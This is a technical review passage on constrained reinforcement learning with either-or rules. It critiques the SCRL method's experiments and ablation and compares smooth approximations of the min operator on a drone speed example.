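MultiplexNet can guarantee compliance because its rules concern the network's own output. A policy network outputs actions, but the farm rule concerns the total each region receives. That total depends on many actions and on how the environment responds to them. When that response is unknown, nobody can write a formula that turns any raw output into a policy that delivers 800 units to region 3. Even a formula for commands can fail. A branch for the drone's slow condition could always output a compliant speed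 command of 1 m/s or less, but the drone would still fly at 2 m/s.

Newer methods handle more kinds of rules, but the engineer must still specify the permitted regions. Pal and Li (2026) point out in *DisjunctiveNet* that MultiplexNet can't represent rules that change with the input. Their network moves each output to the nearest permitted point and includes any limits that always apply in every option. If the engineer includes the drone's range of 2 to 12 m/s, the slow option contains no points and drops out. The infeasible condition causes no trouble here because the engineer has supplied the speed range that rules it out. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) describes a similar output layer for generating tabular data, where a variable's permitted values may form several separate intervals.

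*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) brings the idea into reinforcement learning. Its method first trains a generator of feasible actions and then a policy that chooses among them. The generator learns from a model that judges whether an action is feasible in a given state. That suits a rule about single actions, but the farm's rule applies to the total across all steps over region 2, so no single step breaks it.

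### Letting results guide the choice

Another approach is to learn from experience which condition to train on more. An early version comes from supervised learning, where a network trains on examples with known answers. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) trains networks on puzzles where any one of several solutions is correct. Its simplest method trains the network toward the solution nearest to its current answer, much as the min operator would. The paper shows with a ten-example classification problem that a network trained this way can get permanently stuck on a wrong answer.

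They then tried two remedies. One chooses among the solutions using the probabilities the network assigns to them, and the other trains a separate selector by reinforcement learning. On Sudoku puzzles with several solutions, the nearest-solution method solved 76.9%, the network's own probabilities 80.2% and the trained selector 81.7%. The gains were smaller on Futoshiki, another number puzzle, where the methods solved 70.4%, 70.9% and 71.6%, respectively. Here the selection probabilities change the average push because, unlike in SCRL, no factor cancels them.

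However, every solution in those puzzles was correct, so the selector never had to detect an impossible target. It also received partial credit for each cell of the chosen solution that the network got right. On the drone's task, similar credit could lead the selector to favour the slow condition because the drone nearly meets it. Nandwani and colleagues mention an alternative that gives credit only when the network has fully learned the chosen solution. This would be safer here, although it gives the selector less to learn from.

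*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that chooses between the branches of an "or" based on the agent's learning progress. In the running example, an agent has to fetch either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal while avoiding lava. A "teacher" program assigns short bursts of practice on the subtasks, and a "student" learns a separate policy for each one. The teacher starts by sampling the two keys evenly, then favours the subtasks on which the student is improving and drops the unpromising ones. The method needs no prior knowledge of the environment's dynamics. Shukla and colleagues report that it needs far fewer interactions with the environment than an earlier method that spends a fixed amount of practice on each subtask.

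Progress is a better guide than distance for the drone. Training for slow flight would look promising while the violation fell from 3 to 1, but progress would then stop and a teacher of this kind would switch to another condition. It could also drop a feasible condition too early if that condition is slow to learn. The teacher's subtasks are events that either happen in a run or don't, such as picking up a key, whereas SCRL's conditions limit averages over many runs.

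*ORSO* (2024) treats a related choice, which reward function to train with, as a bandit problem, in which a program divides its tries among several options while learning which works best. Each candidate reward function has its own policy. At every step the algorithm picks one candidate, trains its policy for a while, and scores that policy on the true task reward. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) tests the same kind of selection on a range of practical choices in deep reinforcement learning.

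An engineer could adapt this to an either-or constraint by giving each condition its own penalty and its own policy, then scoring each policy on whether it satisfies the whole constraint. One copy of the drone would train only for slow flight and another only for fast flight, so the two penalties couldn't cancel each other out. The slow copy would get stuck at 2 m/s and fail the test, while the fast copy would reach 10 m/s and pass. The score would have to rank compliance above reward, because with the weaker battery the slow copy gets a return of 6 and the fast copy gets −10.

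## What have the experiments found?

Zhang and colleagues tested SCRL in two simulations. In one, an agent hands out medical supplies in a district of Beijing during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the other, a drone sprays pesticide on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada. Each map is a 50×50 grid with five regions, grouped by level of demand in Beijing and by crop on the farm.

The farm environment comes from Qin and colleagues, whose drone gained a point when the pesticide level below it entered the required range and lost a point when the level left that range. The SCRL version rewards only higher speed. An agent that ignores the rules therefore flies fast, so any compliance has to come from the penalties or from chance.

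Each simulation has three tasks:

- The *situational* task has a single if-then rule, such as the farm rule that region 2 gets at most 300 units or region 3 gets at least 800.
- The *priority* task asks for adequate supply or, failing that, equal shares. In Beijing, adequate supply means 1,000 units for region 2, 200 for region 4 and 800 for region 5.
- The *joint* task asks for adequate supply and equal shares together, so it contains no "or".

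Zhang and colleagues compared SCRL with four older methods. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient) maximizes the reward and ignores the rules. RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization) and CAL (Conservative Augmented Lagrangian) use adjustable penalties. Neither handles rules about density, so Zhang's team gave them a substitute cost for each state and action. DCRL, the method of Qin and colleagues, handles density but can't express "or", so Zhang's team ran two versions of it. DCRL1 tried to satisfy only the first condition of each either-or rule, and DCRL2 only the second.

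The violations below are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Agent | Medical, situational | Medical, priority | Farm, situational | Farm, priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 4.84 ± 0.28 | 30.16 ± 10.61 | 4.85 ± 0.17 | 10.37 ± 0.3 |
| RCPO | 5.07 ± 0.33 | 33.36 ± 0.75 | 11.49 ± 1.55 | 1.26 ± 0.67 |
| CAL | 16.84 ± 13.13 | 13.31 ± 7.37 | 6.71 ± 3.95 | 7.64 ± 2.35 |
| DCRL1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 32.15 ± 4.44 | 3.52 ± 4.76 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
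| DCRL2 | 10.15 ± 9.17 | 7.95 ± 14.14 | 4.69 ± 4.93 | 3.88 ± 4.9 |
| SCRL | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The rewards for the same runs are all negative, and a number closer to zero means that the agent used less of the resource:

| Agent | Medical, situational | Medical, priority | Farm, situational | Farm, priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −2.09 ± 0.01 | −2.74 ± 2.03 | −2.1 ± 0.0 | −2.1 ± 0.02 |
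| RCPO | −2.09 ± 0.01 | −2.1 ± 0.01 | −3.2 ± 0.3 | −3.22 ± 0.18 |
| CAL | −4.05 ± 2.16 | −4.67 ± 1.90 | −3.79 ± 3.34 | −3.74 ± 3.36 |
| DCRL1 | −14.65 ± 1.02 | −3.38 ± 4.06 | −13.69 ± 3.15 | −31.29 ± 16.37 |
| DCRL2 | −11.65 ± 13.94 | −29.77 ± 19.75 | −19.15 ± 14.76 | −15.22 ± 19.15 |
| SCRL | −13.12 ± 3.86 | −18.52 ± 13.17 | −45.37 ± 9.76 | −9.46 ± 1.20 |

SCRL is the only method with a violation at or near zero on all four tasks. That is a good result for the algorithm as a whole, but it doesn't show how much random selection contributed.

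RCPO and CAL are weak baselines here. RCPO violated the constraint by more than DDPG, which wasn't trained to satisfy it, on three of the four tasks, and CAL did so on two. The most likely explanation is that RCPO and CAL were trained with substitute costs that didn't match the constraint.

The joint task supports this reading. It has no "or", so random selection plays no role, yet SCRL still had by far the lowest violation on the farm (4.31, against 13.22 for RCPO, 18.61 for CAL and 20.3 for DCRL). Something else must explain that lead, perhaps that SCRL's penalties come directly from the density conditions, and this may also help it on the either-or tasks. SCRL had no such lead on the medical joint task, where its violation was 37.17 and CAL's was 36.18, a difference well within the spread of SCRL's runs. CAL also had the better reward there (−5.02 against −9.62).

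### Agents told which condition to pursue

DCRL1 and DCRL2 are more useful comparisons because each pursues one condition fixed in advance. Any policy that obeys an either-or rule meets at least one of its conditions, so the best compliant policy is also the best policy for that condition alone. With perfect training, the better of the two DCRL agents would therefore always match SCRL. Where SCRL does better, the difference comes from how well the two methods train.

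On the medical situational task, the better agent, DCRL1, matches SCRL. Both have a violation of zero, and their rewards differ by 1.5, which is only about 1.2 standard errors. An engineer who knew which condition to choose would have gained nothing from SCRL on this task.

On the farm priority task, both agents again have a violation of zero, but DCRL1's reward is much worse (−31.29 against −9.46 for SCRL). DCRL1 pursued adequate supply, and SCRL ended up delivering it too, with a violation of 0.0 on that part of the rule and 15.7 on equal shares. The gap is therefore hard to credit to SCRL's freedom to choose between the two.

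Neither DCRL agent succeeded on the other two tasks. In the medical priority task, DCRL1's target was again adequate supply. SCRL achieved this target, so it was feasible. Yet DCRL1 finished with a violation of 32.15 and a reward of −3.38, both close to DDPG's, so it had hardly reacted to its constraint. Its step size may have been too small, or the method may have worked poorly with three minimums at once. Either way, this looks like a failure of training, and it provides little evidence about the value of choosing between conditions.

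The farm situational task is harder to interpret. SCRL nearly always complied (nine runs at zero and one at 0.1 would give exactly the published 0.01 ± 0.03), but its reward of −45.37 was the worst of any agent on any of the six tasks. One possible reason is that, under the published formula, random selection both discourages the drone from spraying region 2 and rewards it for spraying region 3, as worked out earlier, although either change could be enough to comply.

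Another possibility is that the cap on region 2 was impossible to meet. DDPG flew as fast as it could learn to and still broke the cap, and DCRL1, which pursued only that cap, had an average violation of 3.52. In that case, SCRL would have had to give region 3 its 800 units, which takes a long time, and the task would have contained the kind of infeasible condition that the argument against the min operator is about. But the cap may instead have been feasible and only hard to learn to meet, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

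Zhang and colleagues also tried a farm rule with more options, though they don't give its wording. DCRL ran in four versions, one per condition:

| | SCRL | DCRL1 | DCRL2 | DCRL3 | DCRL4 | DDPG | RCPO | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 10 |
| Reward | −11.8 | −2.1 | −14.2 | −16.7 | −48.3 | −2.1 | −4.2 | −2.3 |

SCRL complied and had a better reward than either of the DCRL agents that complied. Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviations, so it is unclear how reliable the difference of 4.9 from DCRL3 is. Two of the four single-condition agents failed to comply, so this rule is a promising test for the min operator's failure, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the min version on it.

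### The min operator against random selection

The direct evidence is an ablation, an experiment that replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Zhang and colleagues replaced random selection with the min operator and left the rest of SCRL alone:

| Simulation | Violation, min | Violation, random | Reward, min | Reward, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.7 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −16.0 ± 12.0 | −18.5 ± 13.2 |
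| Farm | 0.3 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −13.6 ± 8.2 | −9.5 ± 1.2 |

They describe the min version's violations as slightly higher and say this fits their claim that the min operator may mislead an agent.

According to the caption, these are situational tasks, but the figures for random selection match the priority tasks. In the main results, SCRL's rewards on the priority tasks (−18.52 ± 13.17 and −9.46 ± 1.20) round to the numbers in the ablation, but its rewards on the situational tasks (−13.12 and −45.37) don't. The paper's breakdown of violations into equal shares and adequate supply has the same labelling error, with rows labelled "situational" that only make sense for the priority rule. So the ablation almost certainly compares the two methods on "adequate supply or equal shares".

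These differences may not be reliable, because a single run could account for the min version's published violation of 0.7 ± 2.3 in the medical runs. The paper doesn't give the number of runs in the ablation, but the rows for random selection repeat results from ten runs, so ten is a reasonable guess for the min version too. If nine of the ten runs complied exactly and one had a violation of x, the average would be x/10 and the standard deviation x/√10. With x = 7.3, these round to the published values.

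If no violation is below zero, ten medical runs with that average and spread must include one violation of at least 6.8, and the other nine must add up to less than 0.7. A single bad run therefore accounts for almost all of the medical difference.

One bad run could also explain the farm result. Nine runs with no violation and one with a violation of 2.6 give 0.3 ± 0.8. Other patterns would also fit here, such as two runs with violations of 2.5 and 0.5 and eight with none, but the worst run must account for at least half of the total violation.

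Suppose the two methods are equally likely to fail, and one of the twenty runs in the medical comparison fails. There is a 50% chance that the failed run used the min version. If one run also fails in the farm comparison, there is a 25% chance that both failed runs used the min version. That chance is too high for the result to normally count as evidence of a difference.

The zero failures recorded for random selection are also weak evidence that it is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the standard 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of a method that has not failed in n trials as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten runs, the bound is 26%. If random selection failed one time in five, it would still have about an 11% chance of completing ten runs without a failure.

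The rewards are also inconclusive. The min version earned more in Beijing and less on the farm, but neither difference reaches two standard errors. Its rewards also varied much more on the farm, but a single bad run could explain that, since nine runs at −11 and one at −37 would produce the published −13.6 ± 8.2.

Isolated failed runs are common in this kind of training even when nothing is wrong with the constraint. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method 20 times on each of eight tasks. On the hardest tasks, the uncertainty stayed at about 30% of the average score even with all 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two of the tasks, three runs gave a narrower uncertainty range than 20 did, because the first few happened to have similar scores.

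### Was there an infeasible condition?

Even a convincing difference in violations wouldn't show that the min operator failed for the reason Zhang and colleagues give. Their explanation requires an infeasible condition and an agent that pursues it. They don't show that any condition in the ablation was infeasible or report which condition the agent pursued in the min version.

The obvious suspect is equal shares. As written, the rule requires two totals to match exactly, with no tolerance. A policy that acts partly at random would need its average totals to coincide, and the agent can only estimate those averages from sampled runs. It is therefore plausible that exact equality is nearly unattainable in practice, though this is a conjecture. In the published breakdown, which covers DDPG and SCRL on the priority and joint tasks, the violation of equal shares never falls below 3.8. On the other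 hand, DCRL2 trained for equal shares alone in the medical priority task and had a violation of 7.95 ± 14.14, a spread wide enough that several of its runs may have been close to zero. (Those runs could also have complied by delivering adequate supply.)

If the conjecture is right, the priority rule looks like a natural trap. In both simulations, DDPG came much closer to equal shares than to adequate supply, so an agent that started near that policy and always worked on the nearer option would pursue equal shares. Yet in Beijing at least nine of the ten min runs came close to full compliance, so either the trap was easy to escape or it didn't exist.

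The published min formula suggests why it might not have been there. Every clause of the priority rule contains a supply condition, whose penalty term is never positive, so the smallest term in the clause is never positive either. An agent that applies the formula state by state therefore never receives a penalty under this rule, only bonuses for spraying. While a region is short of supply, its supply factor and the bonus for staying there both keep growing, which pushes the agent toward adequate supply however close it is to equality.

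If the experimental code follows the published formula, the ablation could not have produced the failure it was meant to illustrate, and the bad run in Beijing must have another cause. If the code instead takes the minimum once per policy, the failure was possible, and the bad run may be an example of it. The paper does not include the logs that would settle which is true.

The scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how it combines the violations of several conditions into one number. For DDPG, violations of 7.0 for equal shares and 125.1 for adequate supply become 30.16 in the medical priority task, and 6.9 and 22.9 become 10.37 on the farm. Neither taking the smaller violation (7.0 and 6.9) nor adding the two (132.1 and 29.8) gives those scores. Adding up the smaller violation in each clause doesn't either. It would give at most 21 in the medical task, because only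 three of the six clauses contain the violated half of the equation and each can contribute at most 7.0. The similarity between the bad run's 7.3 and DDPG's 7.0 for equal shares is probably a coincidence rather than a sign that the run was stuck there, since DDPG's own combined score was 30.16.

The numbers aren't in units of pesticide either. Zhang and colleagues mention that DDPG finishes its flight over the farm in 800 steps and that adequate supply takes at least 900, or 300 for each of three regions, so each step delivers one unit. After 800 steps, the regions must be at least 100 units short in total, and the worst of them at least 33 units short. The published shortfall is 22.9, so it must be on some other scale. Without knowing that scale, we can't tell whether the farm's 0.3 is a trivial shortfall or a serious one.

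### Evidence from planning

No one appears to have published an independent replication of the ablation as of December 2026. The closest evidence comes from robot planning, where a program computes a route instead of learning a policy by trial and error.

Ye, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Signal Temporal Logic Planning with Disjunctive Branch Selection*, tested how much a planner benefits from choosing well between the branches of an "or". Their planner scores each branch, favoring those with fewer and simpler subtasks, target regions that are easier to reach on the map, and more generous time limits. It then follows only the branch with the best score. They compared it with the same planner without scoring, using two kinds of vehicle in mazes of three sizes. Scoring raised the success rate in five of the six settings, by 4.2 to 6.9 percentage points, and lowered it by 1.1 points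 in the sixth.

These gains are modest, and even with scoring the planner failed on 24% to 52% of tasks, so choosing the wrong branch can't have been its main problem. The paper also includes an example in which a vehicle may go to any one of three regions, and a random choice leads to a route it can't follow. This randomness differs from SCRL's because the planner draws once and keeps the result, while SCRL draws again at every step. The source of the gain is still relevant, because the scores use information about what the vehicle can reach, and neither the min operator nor SCRL's draw does.

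The charging-station test by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues comes closer to the missing evidence. One station was designed to be impossible to use, yet the exact encoding still steered a robot toward it. Their own method, which fixes one option at a time and moves to the next if it fails, found a valid plan for the same problem, so a solution did exist. With eight robots and slightly shifted positions, the method found a plan in all ten cases after at most six attempts. However, the encoding's failure was shown on only one layout with two starting paths. The solver also had a full model of the robots, which a learning agent doesn't have.

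### An experiment that would settle it

A better experiment would start with a condition known to be infeasible. The earlier farm example would work: the drone has to cross region 2 and can't leave less than 400 units there, but region 3 can still get its 800. On a small grid with known rules of movement, the experimenter can calculate the lowest possible total for region 2 exactly, without telling the agent.

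In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024), a simulated robot had to complete either of two missions. Only one was achievable with certainty, so the researchers knew in advance how good the best policy was. Both missions were possible to some degree, however, so the task had no dead end.

The experiment also needs a control farm with a wider entrance, so that the drone can cross region 2 with only 200 units and both conditions are feasible. A third farm could apply both conditions to the same region ("region 2 gets at most 300 units or at least 800"), because the earlier analysis predicts that random selection will fail there too. On each farm, half the runs should start from a policy closer to the cap and half from one closer to the minimum.

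The explanations then make different predictions:

| Farm | Min, applied once per policy | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions feasible, separate regions | few failures | few failures |
| Cap infeasible, separate regions | many failures, mostly from starts closer to the cap | few failures |
| Cap infeasible, both conditions on region 2 | many failures, mostly from starts closer to the cap | many failures from every start |

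If the min version failed as often on the first farm as on the second, the cause would be ordinary training problems rather than the infeasible condition. The log of each condition's violation and factor, and of which condition the algorithm chose, would show whether the algorithm was optimizing to meet the cap in the failed runs.

The comparison should also include a version that applies the minimum state by state, as in the published formula. Each version should run with and without the switch that stops penalties once a factor reaches zero, since otherwise the switch could cause a difference between min and random selection. Training agents on one condition alone would confirm that the 800 units for region 3 are learnable and not just possible.

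The number of runs needed depends on how often the min operator fails. By the standard formula, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it takes about 97 runs of each version to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 1%. If the min operator fails as often as it did for the zone-crossing drone, which failed from 35% of its starting speeds, about 24 runs of each would distinguish it from a method that fails 5% of the time.

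The way an experimenter scores the runs also affects how many are needed. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent 30 times each on a small grid task, then tested every saved policy three more times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in the final success rate. Detecting the same gap took about a hundred pairs when each run was scored only on whether the agent had learned the task, because 76% of the variation in that yes-or-no verdict came from luck during testing. Whether a policy obeys the rule is also a yes-or-no verdict, so a policy that delivers almost exactly 800 units to region 3 could pass one test and fail the next. The experimenter should therefore test each final policy over many flights and report how far it is from each condition, in units of pesticide.

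These experiments don't need much computing power if the farm is small. Reveron-Fonseca completed 188 training runs on one laptop in about 30 hours.

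## Does a smoother version of min remove the problem?

Unlike random selection, which works on one condition at a time, a smooth formula can give every condition some weight at once. Most of these formulas come from temporal logic, where researchers object to exact minimums and maximums for two reasons.

One problem with min is that it switches abruptly between constraints. For the zone-crossing drone, which must fly at 1 m/s or less or at 10 m/s or more, the smaller violation rises with speed up to 5.5 m/s and then falls, so its slope jumps from 1 to −1 at that point. Many planning algorithms are guaranteed to converge only when slopes change gradually. Neural networks routinely train despite such kinks, so this matters less for a learning agent.

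The other complaint is *masking*, where one part of a rule determines the whole score and the other parts get no training signal. At 4 m/s, for example, the drone's smaller violation is 3, and it would still be 3 if the fast limit were 10 m/s or 100. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) describes both masking and its counterpart in time, *locality*, where a single moment determines the score.

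### Log-sum-exp and softmax

Let x₁ to xₙ be the raw violations, which are negative when a condition holds with room to spare. Log-sum-exp replaces their minimum with

L = −(1/k) · ln(e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)),

and softmax replaces it with a weighted average in which smaller violations count for more:

S = (x₁e^(−kx₁) + … + xₙe^(−kxₙ)) / (e^(−kx₁) + … + e^(−kxₙ)).

The positive number k, which some papers call a temperature, sets how sharp the formula is. Both formulas approach the exact minimum as k grows. Kapoor and colleagues describe a common practice in deep learning of changing k during training so that the formula is more accurate towards the end.

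At any finite k, log-sum-exp underestimates the true minimum, so a violation can count as compliance. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives the maximum error as ln(n)/k. For example, if a policy misses each of two conditions by 0.5 and k is 1, then L = 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which counts as compliance although the policy meets neither condition.

Softmax, by contrast, is never below the true minimum, so a score of zero or less guarantees that some condition holds. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses softmax for "or" for this reason. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a measure *sound* if a passing smoothed score guarantees that the true score also passes. Softmax is sound for "or", but log-sum-exp is sound only as k approaches infinity.

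In the drone example with k = 0.1, every speed from 2 to 12 m/s counts as legal under log-sum-exp, which is −2.4 or lower throughout, and none does under softmax, which never falls below 0.78. A larger k shrinks both errors, but Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, warn that the exponentials then grow so fast that the arithmetic becomes unstable. They propose an exact encoding with adjustable weights on the options. Its best value is the same as the original problem's, but they don't guarantee that a solver will find it. An encoding of this kind failed in the charging-station test by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues.

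Log-sum-exp's error has also given unsafe plans passing scores in simulation. In *SparseMax-∂STL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to stay out of a person's zone until it had picked up a part. The pick could happen at any of 51 sampled moments, so the rule was in effect an "or" with 51 alternatives. The arm had already strayed 1 cm into the zone before the first of these moments, so every alternative failed by the same amount. Log-sum-exp combined the 51 equal failures into a passing score. In a second task, a simulated wheeled robot began with a path that cut 1.5 cm into a forbidden disc. Optimising under log-sum-exp returned a path that cut in by 5.8 cm and still passed. Correcting the score by its largest possible error produced a path that cleared the disc by 4.5 cm.

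Reinforcement learning can introduce a further error. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* drops the logarithm from the formula, which turns a run's score into a plain sum over time steps. This doesn't change the ranking of single runs, but it can change the ranking of policies whose results vary. Suppose there is one time step, k is 1, and a positive robustness score means the run complies with the rule. A policy that always scores 1 gets e¹, or about 2.7. A policy that scores 2 on half its runs and −1 on the rest averages about 3.9, so training would favor it even though it breaks the rule half the time.

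### The generalised mean

A newer formula gets the sign exactly right at any setting. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, introduced it for rules that a planner checks at separate moments. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Trajectory*, extended it to rules that must hold between those moments as well. With the sign reversed to measure violation, their simplified formula for an "or" whose conditions all fail is

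G = (cⁿ + x₁² · x₂² · … · xₙ²)^(1/(2n)) − √c,

where c is a small positive constant that keeps the function smooth. If any violation reaches zero, the product disappears and G = √c − √c = 0. Once a condition holds with room to spare, a second term makes the score negative. The score is therefore zero or less exactly when the rule holds.

For two violated conditions, the formula becomes

G = (c² + x₁²x₂²)^(1/4) − √c.

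As c approaches zero, the expression approaches (x₁²x₂²)^(1/4) = √(x₁x₂), the geometric mean of the two violations. At 4 m/s, the drone's violations are 3 and 6, so the limit is √18 ≈ 4.24. With c = 0.005, the value Uzun and Açıkmeşe use in their example, the result is 4.17.

Each violated condition receives a share of the signal inversely proportional to the size of its violation. At 4 m/s, the slow condition gets 2/3 of the signal and the fast condition gets 1/3. At 2 m/s, the shares are 8/9 and 1/9. In SCRL's draw, a penalty factor cancels this difference, but here none does.

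The geometric mean also removes the dependence on units. Recording the slow condition in kilometres per hour multiplies its violation by 3.6 and the geometric mean by √3.6 at every speed, so the drone still turns back at 5.5 m/s. The same change moved that speed to about 3 m/s under the exact minimum. Log-sum-exp and softmax lack this advantage because they depend on the difference between violations.

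A smoothed min with the exact sign can still give the wrong safety margin. When Damera and colleagues used one version of the generalised mean to request a clearance of 0.2 m, the resulting path had a true margin of less than 0.001 m. An engineer who wants a buffer should build it into the limits themselves, for example by requiring 10.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe demonstrated the method on one simulated quadrotor flight. The vehicle had to stay below 5 m/s until it reached a charging station, then continue to a fixed destination within limits on speed, tilt and thrust. The "or" comes from the timing, since the vehicle could reach the station at any moment. The planner found a valid flight in 10 iterations, which took about 16 milliseconds. The example shows that the formula works with a fast solver, but the station was within reach and they did not compare the formula with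 the exact minimum. The planner also had the vehicle's equations of motion, which a learning agent lacks. Their 2026 follow-up, *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, adds an if-then rule and a more detailed quadrotor, but this is also planning with a known model.

### SparseMax

Damera and colleagues designed their formula to address a different weakness, which appears in long tasks. If a robot breaks a rule briefly and then waits safely for a minute, log-sum-exp spreads its signal over the safe moments too. On the robot arm, the violating moments' share of the signal fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, but stayed at 1 with SparseMax.

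For an "or", SparseMax picks weights p₁ to pₙ that are at least zero and add up to one. In terms of violations, it picks the weights that minimise

p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ + (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₙ²),

and then subtracts γ/(2n) from the result. The first part favours the smallest violation, while the squared terms favour spreading the weight out. The positive number γ sets the balance. With two conditions whose violations differ by d, the nearer one gets a weight of ½ + d/(2γ), up to a maximum of 1. The score is never below the true minimum, so it is sound, and with two conditions it is never more than γ/4 above it.

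The farther condition therefore gets no signal once the violations differ by γ or more. That is useful when a rule must hold at every moment, because all the effort goes to the moments that break it, but in an "or" it brings masking back. Damera and colleagues acknowledge that the solver gets no indication when a part with no signal is about to become important. They also report that SparseMax can be so conservative that it rules out every plan when the margins are tight. Three of their 32 longest optimisation runs never satisfied the solver's own constraint.

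### The drone under each formula

The table uses k = 1 for log-sum-exp and softmax, and γ = 2 for SparseMax. For the generalised mean, it uses the limiting case, which is the geometric mean.

| Speed | Exact minimum | Log-sum-exp | Softmax | Geometric mean | SparseMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 1.50 |
| 4 m/s | 3 | 2.95 | 3.14 | 4.24 | 3.50 |
| 5.5 m/s | 4.5 | 3.81 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
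| 8 m/s | 2 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 3.74 | 2.50 |
| 10 m/s | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

In every column, the score is highest at 5.5 m/s, so a drone that starts at 4 m/s and changes its speed in small steps to lower the score still ends up at 2 m/s, where it breaks the rule.

Other settings don't change this. Between 2 and 10 m/s, the two violations always add up to 9, so any formula that treats the conditions alike gives scores that are symmetric about 5.5 m/s. If the formula also gives more weight to the nearer condition, the score falls as the speed moves away from 5.5 m/s in either direction. For log-sum-exp, the slope at speed v is tanh(k(5.5 − v)), which is positive below 5.5 m/s for every positive k. At 4 m/s, the slope is 0.91 when k = 1 and 0.15 when k = 0.1, so a smaller k pushes the drone less hard, but still toward the slow condition.

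If training starts with a blunt formula and then sharpens it, the reward determines which condition the drone ends up meeting. With k = 0.1, log-sum-exp counts every speed as legal, so the drone faces no penalty at first and settles at the speed with the highest return. With the stronger battery, that speed is 8 m/s, and sharpening the formula then moves the drone up to 10 m/s. With the weaker battery, it is 4 m/s, and sharpening moves the drone down to 2 m/s. The drone's ability to meet either condition is the same with both batteries.

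With the geometric mean, the fast condition contributes substantially to the signal at 2 m/s, but the drone still stays at that speed. Going from 2 to 3 m/s doubles the slow violation, from 1 to 2, while cutting the fast violation by only an eighth, from 8 to 7. The geometric mean falls only if one violation shrinks by a larger factor than the other grows, so speeding up raises it from 2.83 to 3.74.

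### When both conditions can improve

Smoothing helps when the agent can improve one condition without worsening the other. In the farm example where the cap on region 2 is infeasible, region 2 is stuck 100 units over its cap, and region 3, at 650 units, is 150 short. The exact minimum stays at 100 until region 3 has received more than 700 units. Until then, extra deliveries to region 3 reduce reward without lowering the minimum.

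The geometric mean has no flat stretch. It starts at 122, falls to 100 when region 3 reaches 700 units, to 71 at 750, and to zero at 800. The formulas differ widely in how much signal they give region 3 at the start:

| Formula | Push on region 3's violation | Push on region 2's violation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Softmax, k = 0.1 | −0.027 | 1.027 |
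| SparseMax, γ = 50 or less | 0 | 1 |
| SparseMax, γ = 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Geometric mean | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Region 3's larger violation has a small weight, but it still pulls the average up. If region 3 falls further short, its weight shrinks faster than its violation grows, so the average goes down, which is why the number for softmax is negative. Softmax therefore slightly rewards the drone for giving region 3 less, which is worse than masking.

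An engineer could use the geometric mean in constrained reinforcement learning by recalculating the per-step penalty or bonus for each region after each round and multiplying them all by a single penalty factor. With a factor of 1, the drone would lose 0.61 per step over region 2 and gain 0.41 per step over region 3. The drone can't reduce region 2's total any further, but the bonus would keep drawing it to region 3. This is a calculation from the formula, not a published experiment.

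Uzun and colleagues ran a similar test in planning. A vehicle had to travel from one point to another through nine positions, each at most 1.5 units from the last, with at least one inside a circle. On the initial path, the second position was nearest to the circle, but it had to stay within 1.5 units of the fixed start, so it could not get inside. With softmax at k = 25, the planner moved only the second position toward the circle and got stuck. With the generalised mean, it moved the others as well, and one of them reached the circle. So a smooth formula can avoid getting stuck on a condition that can't be met, even when that condition looks closest. It worked here because the other positions could approach the circle without pushing the second one away, whereas the drone can't speed up and slow down at once.

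*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) studies "and" rules, where an agent should get some credit for improving one part while the others stay the same. It warns that too much of this credit can create local minima in complex tasks.

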